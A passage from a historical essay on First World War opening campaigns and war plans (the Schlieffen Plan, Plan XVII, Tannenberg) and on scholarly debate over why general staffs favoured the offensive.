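The plan also depended on keeping the Belgian army away from Antwerp, or at least having enough men to watch it there. The Belgians reached Antwerp around 20 August. Moltke did not have five reserve corps to spare, so he left two outside the city, while a third besieged the French fortress of Maubeuge. None of the three corps was available for the battle near Paris.

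As the armies advanced, they depended more and more on their railheads, the last stations that supply trains could reach. Beyond the railhead, horse-drawn wagons and a few thousand trucks had to carry all supplies. The First Army, on the outer edge of the wheel, had about 84,000 horses, which needed some 900 tons of fodder a day. The wagons and trucks could not deliver that much, so the horses ate green corn from the fields and many fell ill. By early September the railheads of the First and Second Armies were well over 100 kilometers behind the troops, and more than half the trucks had broken down.

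Martin van Creveld studied this supply system in detail and concluded that shortages did not decide the battle of the Marne. The troops lived largely off the country, as Schlieffen had predicted, and enough ammunition reached them.

The infantry of the First Army marched more than 20 kilometers a day for about three weeks in summer heat, and fought the British at Mons and Le Cateau on the way. The army crossed the Somme at the end of August, close to the date on the staff's map, and reached the Marne on 3 September, the thirty-third day of mobilization. The men were exhausted but on schedule. The French and British armies had lost battles and retreated, but the Germans had failed to surround either.

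### Joffre's trains and the battle of the Marne

On 25 August Moltke ordered two army corps, which had just helped to take Namur, to East Prussia, where the Russians had invaded sooner than he expected. Reports of victories had persuaded him that he had almost won in the west. The two corps, which made up four of the right wing's 52 divisions, arrived too late for Tannenberg and also missed the Marne.

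Moltke also kept his left wing attacking toward Nancy into September. Schlieffen had wanted that wing to tie down as many French troops as it could and then send two corps to the right wing. In 1914 it failed to tie down the French, and the corps it sent to the right wing set out too late to matter.

Joseph Joffre, the French commander, needed a new army in the west after his offensives on the frontier had failed. He took troops from Alsace and Lorraine and sent them by rail behind his front, first to the Amiens area and then to Paris. His trains ran on undamaged lines that met at the capital, while the Germans were advancing on foot, away from their own railways. The three armies of the German right wing had about 25 divisions on both 23 August and 6 September, but the number of divisions facing them rose from about 17 to about 41.

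For the plan to work, the French had to leave their troops in the east or move them too late. The German right wing also had to stay outside the French flank, but at the end of August Alexander von Kluck's First Army turned southeast to catch the retreating French. This took it east of Paris and exposed its flank to Joffre's new Sixth Army, which was gathering around the city. Kluck had too few men to go around Paris in any case.

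On 5 September the Sixth Army ran into the troops guarding that flank, near the river Ourcq. Kluck marched his corps back to meet it and held it off, but a gap of 40 kilometers or more opened between his army and the Second Army. British and French troops advanced into the gap. Moltke was in Luxembourg, some 200 kilometers away, with poor radio links and no telephone line to Kluck. He sent a staff officer, Richard Hentsch, to visit the armies by car. On 9 September, the thirty-ninth day of mobilization, Karl von Bülow, commander of the Second Army, decided to retreat, and Hentsch told the First Army to do the same.

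### Bad execution or a hopeless plan

Hermann von Kuhl, Kluck's chief of staff at the Marne, wrote in 1920 that Schlieffen's plan would inevitably have brought victory if the army had kept to it, though he was also defending his own part in the battle. Other officers disagreed. Ehlert and colleagues quote General Georg Wetzell, who thought Moltke had improved the plan. The best argument for Kuhl's view is that the battle was close. Two more corps might have filled the gap between the German armies, and a commander nearer the front might not have let it open.

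1914-1918-online gives three causes for the German failure: poor communication, too few divisions and exhausted troops. Only poor communication was a failure of execution. Schlieffen had written in 1905 that the army was too small, and any army that walked from the German border to the Marne in three weeks would have arrived tired. The railways also favored the defender, since each day's march took the Germans farther from their railheads and brought the French closer to Paris, the center of their network. Moltke could have used his trains better, but he could not have removed this disadvantage.

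A German victory on the Marne would not have been enough either, because the plan called for the destruction of the French army, and a beaten army with railways still behind it could retreat again. Van Creveld thinks a German advance beyond the Marne would soon have halted, because the railheads were too far back, the horses were short of fodder and the men were worn out. Zuber describes a similar outcome in a 1908 exercise. The Germans defeated a French attack, but the French got back to their fortresses, and Moltke told his officers that they now faced a difficult second campaign and a long war in the enemy's heartland.

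France might still have collapsed. Its government had left Paris on 2 September, and another great defeat might have broken its will to go on. In 1940 a German army beat France in about six weeks by a vast envelopment, but it had tanks, trucks and aircraft. The plan for Russia depended on ending the war in the west by the fortieth day, and in 1914 the Germans had a poor chance of doing that, though they had a fair chance of winning the battle.

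The historian Hans Delbrück argued after the war that Germany should instead have defended in the west and attacked in the east. The elder Moltke had planned along similar lines. Delbrück thought that Germany could then have respected Belgian neutrality, which would have made Britain much less eager to fight. French infantry would also have had to attack German positions. He believed that Germany would have quickly beaten the Russian armies in Poland. The younger Moltke doubted that Germany could force a decision in the east, because the Russians had so much room to retreat.

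## French offensive doctrine, Plan XVII and the Battle of the Frontiers

Delbrück's alternative depended on French infantry attacking German positions. In August 1914 they attacked anyway, from Alsace to Belgium, and all five French armies lost their battles within four days. Historians long blamed these defeats on the *offensive à outrance*, or all-out attack, the French version of the cult of the offensive.

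The French army was late to adopt an offensive doctrine. Cosson (2014), in *Pre-war Military Planning (France)*, shows that the staff's first twelve war plans after 1870 kept the army on the defensive near the German border. The alliance with Russia and a larger army then allowed bolder plans. Under Plan XVI of 1909, the French would hold a large mass of troops in the center and counterattack wherever the Germans came. French tactics followed a similar sequence, with a small force engaging the enemy and covering the commander while he decided where to commit his main body.

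### Grandmaison and Michel

Colonel Louis de Grandmaison, who headed the staff's operations bureau, attacked this method in two lectures to staff officers in February 1911, published as Grandmaison (1911), *La notion de sûreté et l'engagement des grandes unités*. *Sûreté*, or security, meant the precautions that protect an army from surprise, such as scouts, advance guards and reserves. Grandmaison objected that a commander who waited behind these precautions let the enemy attack first. He wanted large formations to attack quickly and on a wide front, because an enemy busy defending himself could do little harm. He told his listeners to carry the offensive spirit to excess, and said that even this might not be enough.

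It is uncertain how many officers agreed with him. Sanders (2026) describes a near consensus among intelligent and experienced officers in *The Men Who Brought the Doctrine of the Offensive à Outrance*, but Cosson thinks the new theories were still in dispute when the war began. One opponent was General Édouard de Castelnau, who lectured to senior officers in the same year. According to the Theatrum Belli article *Août 1914*, which draws on Castelnau's papers and generally takes his side, he argued that the army needed a single doctrine, practiced until it became habit, and that the field regulations of 1904 already supplied one.

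In 1911 General Victor Michel, who would have commanded the French army in wartime, expected the Germans to invade through Belgium on both sides of the river Meuse, with reservists in their front line. He proposed stationing nearly half a million men along the Belgian border. To find them, he wanted to pair each active regiment with a regiment of reservists. The other generals on the Superior Council of War rejected the scheme in July because they thought it too defensive and did not trust reservists to fight beside regular troops. The war minister, Adolphe Messimy, removed Michel from his post.

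Michel had foreseen the German campaign better than anyone who voted against him. It is less clear whether his plan would have worked, because it would have left fewer men in Lorraine and put half-trained regiments in the path of the strongest German armies.

Messimy eventually chose Joseph Joffre as successor. Joffre was an engineer who was good at logistics and had no strong political attachments. Until then the Republic had assigned one general to prepare the army in peacetime and another to lead it in war. Joffre held both powers, and Cosson argues that this helped his staff spread its views on doctrine.

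New regulations followed in 1913. The one on handling large formations stated that the army now accepted no other law than the offensive, the sentence that gave Sanders's RAND study *No other law* (1987) its title. It also stated that "battles are above all moral struggles", that victory went to the side with the stronger will, not the one with fewer losses, and that a single great battle might decide the war.

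The body of the 1913 text was milder than its introduction. Theatrum Belli finds that the body differed little from the French regulations of 1895 and 1904, or from the German infantry manual of 1906. All recommended attack, warned about the effects of modern fire, and told infantry to use cover and work with the artillery. The war came before most units could absorb the new rules. Several years of lectures, articles and staff college teaching probably influenced officers more than the 1913 text did.

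### What Plan XVII settled

Plan XVII, which came into force in the spring of 1914, set out how the army would mobilize and concentrate near the frontier. It specified where each corps would get off its trains but not how the war would then proceed. Four armies were to line the border from the Vosges to the Belgian Ardennes, with another in reserve behind them. In a variant for a German march through Belgium, the reserve army would move into the line and the left-hand army would shift north. Joffre ordered the variant on 2 August, before the Germans had crossed the Belgian frontier.

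Joffre set out his intentions in a separate secret directive of 7 February 1914, which went to each army commander. He announced that he would attack the German armies with all his forces united, in two main actions, one on the right between the Vosges and the Moselle and the other on the left, north of Verdun and Metz. The directive was otherwise vague. Three of the five commanders raised objections, according to Theatrum Belli. When General Pierre Ruffey said that things would not happen that way, Joffre answered that this was how he saw them. General Charles Lanrezac sent a written warning in July, and after the war a member of parliament found the envelope still sealed.

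Joffre had fewer options than the plan suggests, because his government would not let him enter Belgium before the Germans did. France wanted British support and might have lost it by violating Belgian neutrality. Cosson points out that the French could therefore only wait for the Germans to move or attack on the difficult ground of Lorraine.

The alliance with Russia discouraged France from waiting to attack. At conferences in 1912 and 1913, the French and Russian chiefs of staff set a timetable for carrying out their convention of 1892. The French promised to put about 1.5 million men on their northeastern frontier and to begin attacking on the eleventh day of mobilization. The Russians promised to send at least 800,000 men against Germany and to attack as soon as the fifteenth day had passed. Each ally feared that the Germans would crush it while the other was still getting ready. If the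 French stayed behind their forts, they could hardly ask the Russians to invade East Prussia before the Russian army was complete. Cosson notes that the French government and the General Staff, which often disagreed, were united on this policy from 1911 to 1913.

### Reservists and light guns

Joffre's staff badly underestimated the size of the German attack. They knew Germany would form reserve corps, but expected it to use them behind the front, for sieges and for guarding railways. With only its active corps at the front, Germany would not have had enough men to hold Lorraine and also send a strong force across the Meuse into central Belgium. The French therefore expected any German advance through Belgium to stay mostly east and south of the river.

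The same assumption, that Germany would not use reserve corps in the front line, made a wide German sweep seem to favor the French. In a widely repeated exchange, the governor of Lille asked Castelnau, then Joffre's deputy, what would happen if the Germans came as far as his city. Castelnau is supposed to have measured the distance on a map and replied that the German line would be so thin that the French could cut it in half. If the story is accurate, Castelnau, the doctrine's most prominent critic, shared the mistaken assumption. In August 1914 German reserve corps marched and fought alongside the active ones.

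Reports from the field did not correct the mistake in time. According to the history blog Magistoria (2020), General Jean-François Sordet's cavalry corps rode 180 kilometers in three days through southern Belgium, as far as Charleroi, without seeing any large enemy force. The main German advance had not yet begun, but Joffre took the report as confirming what he already believed.

French officers also relied too much on one gun. A battery of four 75-millimeter guns could drop 24 to 32 shells on a target in a sudden burst, and Cosson says the weapon permitted "insane boldness" in the infantry. The gun was excellent against troops in the open, but its shells flew on a flat path, so it could not easily hit men behind a hill or in a deep trench. The artillery regulations of 1910 nevertheless stated that light, mobile field artillery would meet almost every need, and that long range and heavy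 calibers were of no use.

The Germans concluded from the siege of Plevna that howitzers, which fire heavy shells in a high arc, should travel with the field army. A German active corps of 1914 had 160 guns, including 36 light howitzers and 16 heavy ones of 15 centimeters. A French corps had 120, all of them 75-millimeter guns. France had heavier guns, but few could move with the troops, and the 75s lacked the range to reach the German heavy batteries.

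### August 1914

The French first attacked in Alsace, which Germany had taken from them in 1871. A corps entered Mulhouse on 8 August, and the Germans drove it out within two days. A larger force took the city again on 19 August but gave it up soon afterward because Joffre needed the troops elsewhere.

The main attack began in Lorraine on 14 August, the thirteenth day of French mobilization. General Auguste Dubail's First Army and Castelnau's Second Army advanced for several days while the Germans fell back. On 20 August the Germans counterattacked and beat Castelnau at Morhange and Dubail at Sarrebourg. Joffre had by then moved two of Castelnau's corps to the French left, leaving him with three corps against four German ones. French intelligence had intercepted messages from several large German units near Morhange, but Theatrum Belli reports that General Henri Berthelot, Joffre's closest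 adviser on operations, dismissed the warning.

Joffre had meanwhile decided to attack with his other three armies. He and Berthelot knew that the Germans were strong in Lorraine and were also sending troops into Belgium, so they concluded that the German center, in Luxembourg and the Belgian Ardennes, must be weak. The Third and Fourth Armies were to strike it there, and Lanrezac's Fifth Army was to stop the Germans near Namur. But two German armies, about as strong as the two French ones, were advancing through the Ardennes toward them.

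French and German armies collided on 22 August in fog, on narrow forest roads. The nine French corps fought separate battles, and most of them lost. At Rossignol the Germans surrounded a division of the Colonial Corps, made up of long-serving regulars, and more than 7,000 French soldiers died in and around the village. The two French armies fell back about 25 kilometers.

Lanrezac was fighting at the same time on the river Sambre, around Charleroi. Karl von Bülow's army attacked him from the north on 21 August, and another German army threatened his right flank from the Meuse. He retreated on the night of 23 August, probably just in time to save his army. Hanotaux (1917), in *L'Énigme de Charleroi*, considered this the most strategically important part of the Battle of the Frontiers, and he had a good case. More men died in the Ardennes, but on the Sambre the Germans were close to outflanking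 the French line.

Losses were enormous, though the figures are uncertain. Theatrum Belli gives 200,000 French casualties for 20 to 23 August, but the French official history counted about 206,000 for the whole of August, so the first figure is probably the total for the month.

The usual figure for French deaths on 22 August is 27,000. Steg (2021) uses it in *Death in the Ardennes*, and the book's publisher compares it with French losses in the entire Algerian War. IRSEM (2025), the French defense ministry's research institute, gives 40,000 dead on both sides, 13,000 of them German. It places all the French deaths in the Ardennes, while the publisher's description of Steg's book gives the same number for the whole day, which included fighting on the Sambre. The German figure may include wounded and missing men, because armies usually counted them in their reported losses. The French staff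 could not count the dead that night because the army was retreating, had left many of its dead behind, and could at first list them only as missing. The day was very probably the deadliest in French military history, but 27,000 is an estimate.

### How much of the loss doctrine explains

Joffre blamed his troops for the defeat, telling the war minister on 24 August that his corps had outnumbered the enemy but had not shown the offensive qualities he expected. In fact they had not outnumbered the Germans, either at Morhange or over the front as a whole. After the war many writers blamed Grandmaison instead.

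Comparison with Germany weakens the explanation that offensive doctrine caused the French defeats. German manuals praised the attack too, and Marril (2014), in *L'offensive à outrance*, describes the all-out offensive as a doctrine that all the great military powers shared. If so, doctrine can explain why so many men died on both sides in August 1914, but not why the French usually lost.

Training explains part of the difference. Theatrum Belli reports that Germany had 22 camps large enough for a corps to maneuver in, and France had four. Every German unit spent at least three weeks a year in camp, but only a third of French regiments did. French conscripts also did chores that the German army paid civilians to do, so a captain rarely had more than half his company on the training ground. He got used to directing 80 quiet men by voice, but in war he had to lead far more in the noise of shellfire.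 A sergeant at Morhange wrote in his notebook that his frightened men often shot at other Frenchmen but luckily aimed too high to hit many.

Lack of money was one cause. Between 1901 and 1911 the French parliament voted only about 70 percent of what the army needed for equipment and training grounds. Cosson adds that after 1905 conscripts served two years instead of three, and many officers thought this too short to teach soldiers to act on their own. The all-out attack appealed to them partly because it was simple to teach. On this view, poor training helped to produce the doctrine, which then gave the army a reason not to train its men better.

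Castelnau's own army offers a better test than the battle of Mons on 23 August, which Theatrum Belli uses. Well-trained British riflemen held off a larger German force at Mons while the French were losing, but they were defending a canal and retreated the next day. Four days after Morhange, the Germans pursuing Castelnau advanced into the gap of Charmes, south of Nancy, and he struck their flank and beat them. His men had learned nothing new about shooting in four days, but the Germans were now in the open, where the crews of the 75s could see them. Castelnau also knew where the enemy was, because he had put all his army's aircraft under his own command after corps commanders refused to believe what the pilots told them.

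The victory at Charmes suggests that poor reconnaissance and the lack of heavy guns contributed more to the defeats of 20 to 23 August than any weakness in the soldiers. Les Chemins de la mémoire's *L'épreuve du feu* similarly observes that the army won on the Marne two weeks after every part of it had failed on the frontier.

Doctrine influenced French reconnaissance and artillery. Grandmaison's lectures had taught staff officers that too much concern for security lost battles. Berthelot could have ignored an intelligence report without those lectures, but it was easier in an army that prized speed and will. French gunners had also done without heavy artillery partly because they thought it would slow the advance. Doctrine probably did more damage by making scouting and heavy guns seem unimportant than by sending men forward with bayonets.

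The Ardennes are the clearest case. Many French columns marched into the forest expecting no serious fight that day, and by the time their commanders understood the position, they could not get their artillery off the road. Had the infantry known the Germans were there, it could have stopped at the edge of the woods and waited for its guns.

An older argument blamed the regular officers, who had supposedly imposed the offensive because they despised reservists and the politicians who favored a citizen army. Douglas Porch rejected this account in *The March to the Marne* (reviewed in Bond, 1982). The treatment of Michel's plan shows that the contempt for reservists was real, but not that it produced the doctrine, since a general could distrust reservists and still prefer to defend.

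### What Joffre wanted from his attacks

In the older view, Joffre attacked because he believed in attacking and could not see what the Germans were doing. Stewart (1967), in *Lanrezac, Joffre, and Plan XVII*, admires Joffre's iron will in the later crisis but largely blames his "blindness and strategic inadequacy" for the losses of August. Sanders concluded that the best people, with the best intentions, had chosen a doctrine that was completely wrong for its time.

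More recent historians explain Joffre's strategy mainly through the alliance with Russia. Robert Doughty, an American specialist on the French army, argues that Joffre planned to put pressure on Germany from both sides, which meant that France had to attack when Russia did. Morgan-Owen goes further, describing Joffre's offensives as limited attacks meant to tie down German troops and expose East Prussia to the Russians. Over time, their combined effect, rather than one great battle, was supposed to convince German leaders that they had to negotiate. Joffre claimed after the war that he had meant his first strike to open the battle, not to win it at once. Cosson doubts this, given how French officers thought before the war.

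The dates support the revised account for Lorraine. Joffre attacked there on 14 August, close to the promised date, and the Russians crossed into East Prussia on 17 August. Whatever he thought about doctrine, he had to attack to keep his promise to Russia, the ally on which France depended.

The account explains the following week less well. Joffre could have kept his promise with the Lorraine offensive alone. The Germans had already committed most of their army to the west and were attacking, so the French did not need to enter the Ardennes to keep them there. Joffre went in because he thought he had found a weak point. Attacking with all five armies before he knew where the enemy was does not look like a limited operation, and in his February directive he had written of using all his forces together. He probably hoped for a major victory in the Ardennes, perhaps one that would wreck the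 German campaign.

This does not prove that Joffre expected the war to end there, since a general can try to win the first great battle and still expect many more. He told his subordinates very little, so historians have to judge his aims from a vague directive, his orders in August and memoirs he wrote after the war, when he had good reason to say he had never staked everything on those attacks.

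France gained something from its agreement with Russia, since the Russian invasion of East Prussia drew off two corps that the Germans later needed at the Marne. The French attacks had not pinned those corps down, and the failure of the attacks had made the younger Moltke more willing to send the corps east.

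## Why general staffs preferred to attack

By 1914 the German, French and Russian armies all planned to open a war by attacking, although each had worked with more cautious plans at some point in the previous 25 years. The American political scientist Jack Snyder tried to explain why in his book *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984) and his article *Civil-Military Relations and the Cult of the Offensive* (Snyder, 1984). He argued that all three offensives failed and that each damaged the side that launched it. The march through Belgium brought Britain into the war. The French attacks left too few men to meet the German right wing, and the invasion of East Prussia used up Russian troops who could have fought Austria-Hungary. Schlieffen's own war games had shown that a defender could defeat an invasion by moving troops on its own railways. Snyder concluded that the staffs chose to attack largely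 because of the needs of the armies themselves.

### What an army gains by planning to attack

Snyder thought that most armies lean toward the offensive because it suits them as organizations. A defender must wait to see where the enemy is going, then improvise, but an attacker can choose his route and plan the trains and marches years ahead. An attack plan also leaves diplomats and ministers little to decide once mobilization begins, which protects the officers' independence. Attacking helps armies win money and prestige too, since a general who promises a quick, easy victory can offer the public more than one who promises to hold a line of forts.

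Armies that plan to defend have the same interests as armies that plan to attack, so those interests alone cannot explain why three staffs turned to the offensive. Snyder argued that the preference for attack prevails when relations between soldiers and civilians are bad. Ministers may fail to supervise planning, or officers may come to see them as a threat to the army.

He also described a habit of mind that gave a chapter of his book its title, "The 'Necessary' Is Possible". If a staff believes that only a quick victory can save the country, an officer who shows that the plan will probably fail also shows that the country will probably lose. Few planners can work for years expecting defeat, so they are more likely to keep the plan and stop discussing its weak points.

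### Germany: planners without supervision

Germany's civilian leaders hardly interfered with the army's war plans. According to Snyder, Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow gave way at once when he learned that Schlieffen meant to violate Belgian neutrality. Gottlieb von Jagow, a later foreign secretary, dropped the subject after the younger Moltke sent him a memorandum. The plan also fit poorly with German diplomacy, because before 1914 the government mostly wanted to win limited disputes by threatening force, as it tried to do over Morocco in 1905, but the army could mobilize only for a full-scale war. Snyder takes this mismatch as evidence that the plan came from the staff rather than from the government's ambitions.

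The staff also protected its plan from unwelcome results. War games around 1900 had shown that a small German force could hold off a French attack, so it was reasonable to consider defending in the west. In 1912, after Austria-Hungary complained that it would get too little help against Russia, the staff played a game in which most of the German army went east, and the French overran Alsace-Lorraine. Snyder says the staff rigged the game by giving the attackers Belgian and Dutch troops and leaving unrealistically few German defenders. Foley's warning about reading too much into staff exercises applies again here, so the lopsided game is weak evidence of self-deception. It matters more that the staff used the result to reject defending in the west.

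Snyder found the clearest sign of wishful planning in successive drafts of the Schlieffen Plan. The early drafts discussed the shortage of troops, the difficulty of supply, and the danger that the French would shift forces by rail or the Russians would attack early. Later drafts dropped these worries, although nobody had solved the problems. Snyder's account is somewhat oversimplified, since Schlieffen still admitted the shortage of men in his last memorandum. But Schlieffen also relied on army corps that did not exist, which is a good example of treating something as possible because it was necessary.

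### France: attack as a defense of the army

In France, Snyder argued, officers adopted the offensive to protect the army from politicians. Republicans wanted conscripts to serve for a shorter time and reservists to do more of the fighting. Both sides agreed that short-service soldiers could defend but that only a disciplined, professional army could attack. Officers who wanted longer service therefore had reason to insist that France must attack. Captain Georges Gilbert had made this case in the late nineteenth century, but ministers such as Charles de Freycinet treated the army with respect at the time, and it accepted three-year service and plans that mixed attack with defense.

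The Dreyfus affair destroyed this trust. The army had convicted Captain Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer, of spying for Germany in 1894, and many of its leaders resisted admitting he was innocent. Louis André, war minister from 1900, promoted officers for their politics, limited their power to punish soldiers and supported the cut to two-year service. In Snyder's account, Grandmaison's circle responded by reviving Gilbert's ideas, and Joffre and other senior officers then used them to discredit General Michel's plan for a defensive line manned partly by reservists. In 1913, Joffre succeeded in getting three-year service restored.

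The order of events fits Snyder's theory, but the gap between them is long. André left office in 1904, and the staff kept its counterattack plan until 1911. Civilians also helped make the change, since a war minister dismissed Michel and appointed Joffre. Cosson's explanation for the doctrine's appeal, that it was simple to teach to two-year conscripts, conflicts with Snyder's. Officers may have used both arguments, but they could not consistently believe that attacking was the simplest method for half-trained soldiers and also too hard for them.

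### Russia: two enemies and two offensives

Russian generals and their French allies had disagreed since the alliance began about whether Russia should concentrate its forces against Germany or Austria-Hungary. Luntinen's *French Information on the Russian War Plans 1880-1914* (1984) describes talks in 1890 between the two chiefs of staff, Nikolai Obruchev and Raoul de Boisdeffre. Obruchev said that Russia would send its main forces against Austria-Hungary whatever the Germans did to France. He expected the Austrian empire to collapse if Russia struck early, because its Slav peoples would not fight. Boisdeffre answered that the allies should beat the most dangerous enemy first. The convention of 1892 committed a large Russian force against Germany, but Obruchev's staff went on thinking about Austria.

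After its defeat by Japan and the revolution of 1905, Russia became cautious. Sergeev (2014), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)*, explains that Mobilization Schedule 18, the plan of 1910, assembled the armies well back from the frontier. The staff feared that Turkey and even Japan might join the war, and thought that modernizing the frontier forts would cost too much. Russian Poland extended west between German East Prussia and Austrian Galicia, so troops there could be attacked from the north and south at once. But armies that assembled deep inside Russia could do little to help France in the first weeks of a war.

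Two groups then proposed different offensives. Mikhail Alekseev, of the Kiev military district, wanted to destroy Austria-Hungary by driving on Budapest and then Vienna. Yuri Danilov, the staff officer in charge of operational planning, wanted to invade East Prussia and take Königsberg. He calculated that the march on Paris would leave Germany weak in the east for about sixty days.

According to Snyder, the two men's jobs partly explain their choices. Alekseev planned for the Austrian front, and Danilov handled the alliance with France. Alekseev was also more confident by temperament. He believed Russia could beat the Austrians and then face the Germans, while Danilov thought Russia had no chance against Germany without France and so had to keep France in the war. Most field commanders supported Alekseev because Galicia was flat, while East Prussia had lakes, forests and strong defenses.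 The General Staff backed Danilov, as did General Yakov Zhilinskii, who had made the agreements with Joffre.

Early in 1912 Russia's leading generals settled the argument by adopting both offensives, in what became Schedule 19. If Germany attacked France first, which the staff expected, the First and Second Armies would invade East Prussia while the Third, Fourth, Fifth and Eighth attacked Austria-Hungary. If Germany attacked Russia first, the Fourth Army would go north as well. Both attacks were to start before the army had finished mobilizing. By 1913 the staff expected to be ready in 13 to 15 days, but troops from the Caucasus and Central Asia would need up to 40.

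The compromise left neither offensive with a large advantage in numbers. On the Austrian front, Russian intelligence counted 625 to 673 enemy battalions against 728 Russian ones, an advantage of between 8 and 16 percent. Sergeev puts the Russian force in East Prussia at 17½ infantry divisions and 8½ cavalry divisions. The Germans had 15 infantry divisions and one cavalry division.

Snyder blames Russia's double offensive on the lack of anyone above the generals who could choose between their plans. Luntinen also stresses that the Russian army answered only to the emperor, not to a government. In principle Nicholas II could have decided, but he approved the compromise. Sergeev judges the generals more favorably. They believed that both offensives would have a good chance of success because Germany would be attacking France, and they were right that most of the German army would be in the west.

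### Tannenberg

The two Russian armies that invaded East Prussia had to advance on either side of the Masurian Lakes. Paul von Rennenkampf's First Army came from the east and Alexander Samsonov's Second Army from the south, planning to trap the Germans between them. Zhilinskii commanded both from far behind the front. Rennenkampf crossed the frontier in force on 17 August and won a battle at Gumbinnen three days later. The German commander, Max von Prittwitz, told the younger Moltke that he meant to retreat behind the Vistula. Moltke replaced him with Paul von Hindenburg and sent Erich Ludendorff as chief of staff.

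Rennenkampf did not pursue the Germans closely after Gumbinnen. They left little more than cavalry in front of him and moved the rest of their army against Samsonov, partly by rail. Russian headquarters were sending some orders by uncoded radio, so the Germans knew that Rennenkampf was not coming to help Samsonov. Samsonov's men had marched for days on sandy roads with too little food because the army had set out before its supply columns were complete. Between 26 and 30 August the Germans beat his flanks, surrounded his center and took about 90,000 prisoners. Samsonov shot himself. In September the Germans drove Rennenkampf out of East Prussia as well.

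Snyder traces the disaster in East Prussia to the same kind of thinking he found in Berlin. Danilov thought France would fall unless Russia won quickly, so he chose a pincer movement that required good timing between two armies that could not support each other. The Russians had slightly more infantry in the province than the Germans, but the Masurian Lakes divided their force, so the Germans could outnumber either half. A slower advance by one concentrated army would have been safer, though it would have given France less help in August. Bad generalship also mattered, since Rennenkampf might have saved Samsonov by moving sooner.

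In Galicia, Alekseev's optimism was largely justified. The Russians took Lemberg, the provincial capital, on 3 September, and the Austro-Hungarian army lost more than 300,000 men in the campaign. Obruchev had predicted that it would collapse, but it did not, and the war in the east went on for three more years. Russia might have won more if its two armies in East Prussia had been in Galicia instead, but Germany would then have been free to send troops there too.

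### Sagan's objection

In *1914 Revisited* (1986), a reply to Snyder, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that offensive plans followed from the alliances. A state that only defends its own border cannot rescue an ally under attack elsewhere. If Germany concentrated against Russia, France could help only by attacking Germany. Russia had to attack Austria-Hungary to protect Serbia, and Germany had to attack Russia to protect Austria-Hungary. Some states also wanted territory, which they could take only by attacking.

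Sagan accepted that defensive plans would have made the crisis of 1914 less dangerous, because nobody would have needed to strike first. But they would also have left exposed allies without protection and made threats on their behalf less credible. He pointed to 1938 and 1939, when France had a defensive army and could do almost nothing for Czechoslovakia or Poland. He also thought Snyder had exaggerated how hopeless the offensives were, since the Germans came close to Paris. In his view, defenders had an advantage, but an attacker with enough men could still win.

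Snyder and Sagan were also arguing about nuclear weapons. Snyder compared the armies of 1914 with the Soviet military of his own day, and other writers used the cult of the offensive to argue against American plans to strike Soviet nuclear forces. Sagan thought such plans made American promises to NATO allies more believable. These concerns explain why Snyder stressed the dangers of offensive plans and Sagan their uses, but they do not invalidate either history.

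Snyder and Sagan continued the exchange in the journal's next issue. Snyder's cases already contain the main answer to Sagan, which is that a promise to an ally can explain why a state attacked without explaining why it chose that particular attack. Germany is the hardest case for Sagan because its offensive did very little for Austria-Hungary, the ally whose safety supposedly required it, and left that ally to face most of the Russian army. Sagan attributed the German plan partly to special circumstances, such as Russia's slow mobilization and the chance to seize the railways at Liège. These are good reasons for attacking France before Russia, but they are not about protecting an ally.

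France and Russia fit his argument better. Danilov attacked East Prussia mainly to help France, and the invasion did weaken the Germans before the Marne. A Russian staff that thought only of its own interests would probably have sent those armies to Galicia. The alliance explains the northern offensive, and the generals' rivalry explains why Russia tried it alongside the southern one with so small a margin in each.

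### Van Evera on what armies tell civilians

Stephen Van Evera (2001) sets out a general theory of military bias in *Militarism*, a draft book chapter. He argues that officers overstate how easily an attacker can win because they want a large, well-funded and independent army and have to persuade civilians to pay for it. An army seems more necessary if neighbors are hostile and conquest is easy, because the country can then both suffer invasion and profit from invading others. Ministers may believe the exaggeration, and after enough repetition the officers may come to believe it too. Van Evera rejects the old accusation that officers want war because it is their livelihood.

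Van Evera gives reasons why armies do this more than other government departments. An officer can rarely take his skills to another employer, and most officers retire in mid-life unless the army grows and creates senior posts. New missions threaten people whose expertise is in the old ones. Secrecy also leaves ministers with few sources of information outside the army.

Van Evera's theory predicts that officers will exaggerate the dangers that justify more troops or an offensive and play down those that would justify a defensive plan, whereas officers who merely worried too much would exaggerate every danger. Schlieffen neglected the French 75-millimeter gun, the demolition of railways and a British blockade, all of which counted against his invasion. The French army underestimated the German advance through Belgium, a danger that would have supported a plan like Michel's.

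Danilov fits less easily. He expected so many countries to join the war against Russia that a critic said he had "left out only the Martians". In 1910 those fears supported a defensive plan. The German War Ministry, also run by soldiers, resisted the General Staff's demands for more men, partly because a larger army would have needed more officers from outside the nobility. Van Evera allows for this by saying that organizations will give up growth to preserve their character. But with that addition, the theory can explain both an army that wants to expand and one that does not, which makes it harder to test.

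Van Evera himself limits the theory's scope. He finds full-blown militarism only in Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1945, and a milder form in France and Russia. He notes that in Hitler's Germany the generals were more cautious than the civilian leaders.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A comparison of France and Germany counts against the idea that a stronger government would by itself have produced a defensive plan. Both general staffs wanted to enter Belgium. The French government refused and the German government gave way, but French ministers let Joffre attack in Lorraine and wanted Russia to attack as well. Civilian control decided whether France would violate Belgian neutrality, and had much less effect on whether it would take the offensive.

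France and Russia were allies from the early 1890s, but France did not adopt an all-out offensive until 1911, and Russia still had a defensive plan in 1910. The alliance alone therefore did not require the plans of 1914. Sagan could reply that the alliance required more of its members as Russia recovered from its defeat by Japan and German intentions became clearer. The Russian staff did shorten its mobilization in those years, and the French pressed it to promise an earlier attack. For Russia, this explains the timing better than a change in civil-military relations does, since the generals answered to the emperor both before and after 1910.

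The French repeatedly asked Russia to advance from Poland toward Berlin, but Sergeev finds no Russian plan for such an attack in the first weeks of the war. The Russians chose East Prussia because the Germans there could have struck from behind any army marching on Berlin. That sound military reason is enough to explain the choice, without the alliance or the interests of the staff. Snyder's explanation is strongest for Germany, because its planners dropped their eastern plan in 1913, which removed an option that both their ally and their own diplomats could have used.

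## The economic case for a short war, and the shell shortages of 1914-15

Officers who planned for a quick victory also had an economic argument for it. Many soldiers, bankers and economists believed that an industrial country could not keep up a great war for more than a few months. They reasoned in four steps:

1. Mobilization takes millions of men out of factories, mines and farms within a fortnight.
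2. Foreign trade stops, because enemies no longer buy from each other and ships stay in port. Merchants cannot pay what they owe, so banks stop lending.
3. Factories close for lack of workers, materials and customers. People lose their wages, and the state loses taxes just when it has to pay for the army.
4. Within months, governments must make peace or face bankruptcy, hunger and perhaps revolution.

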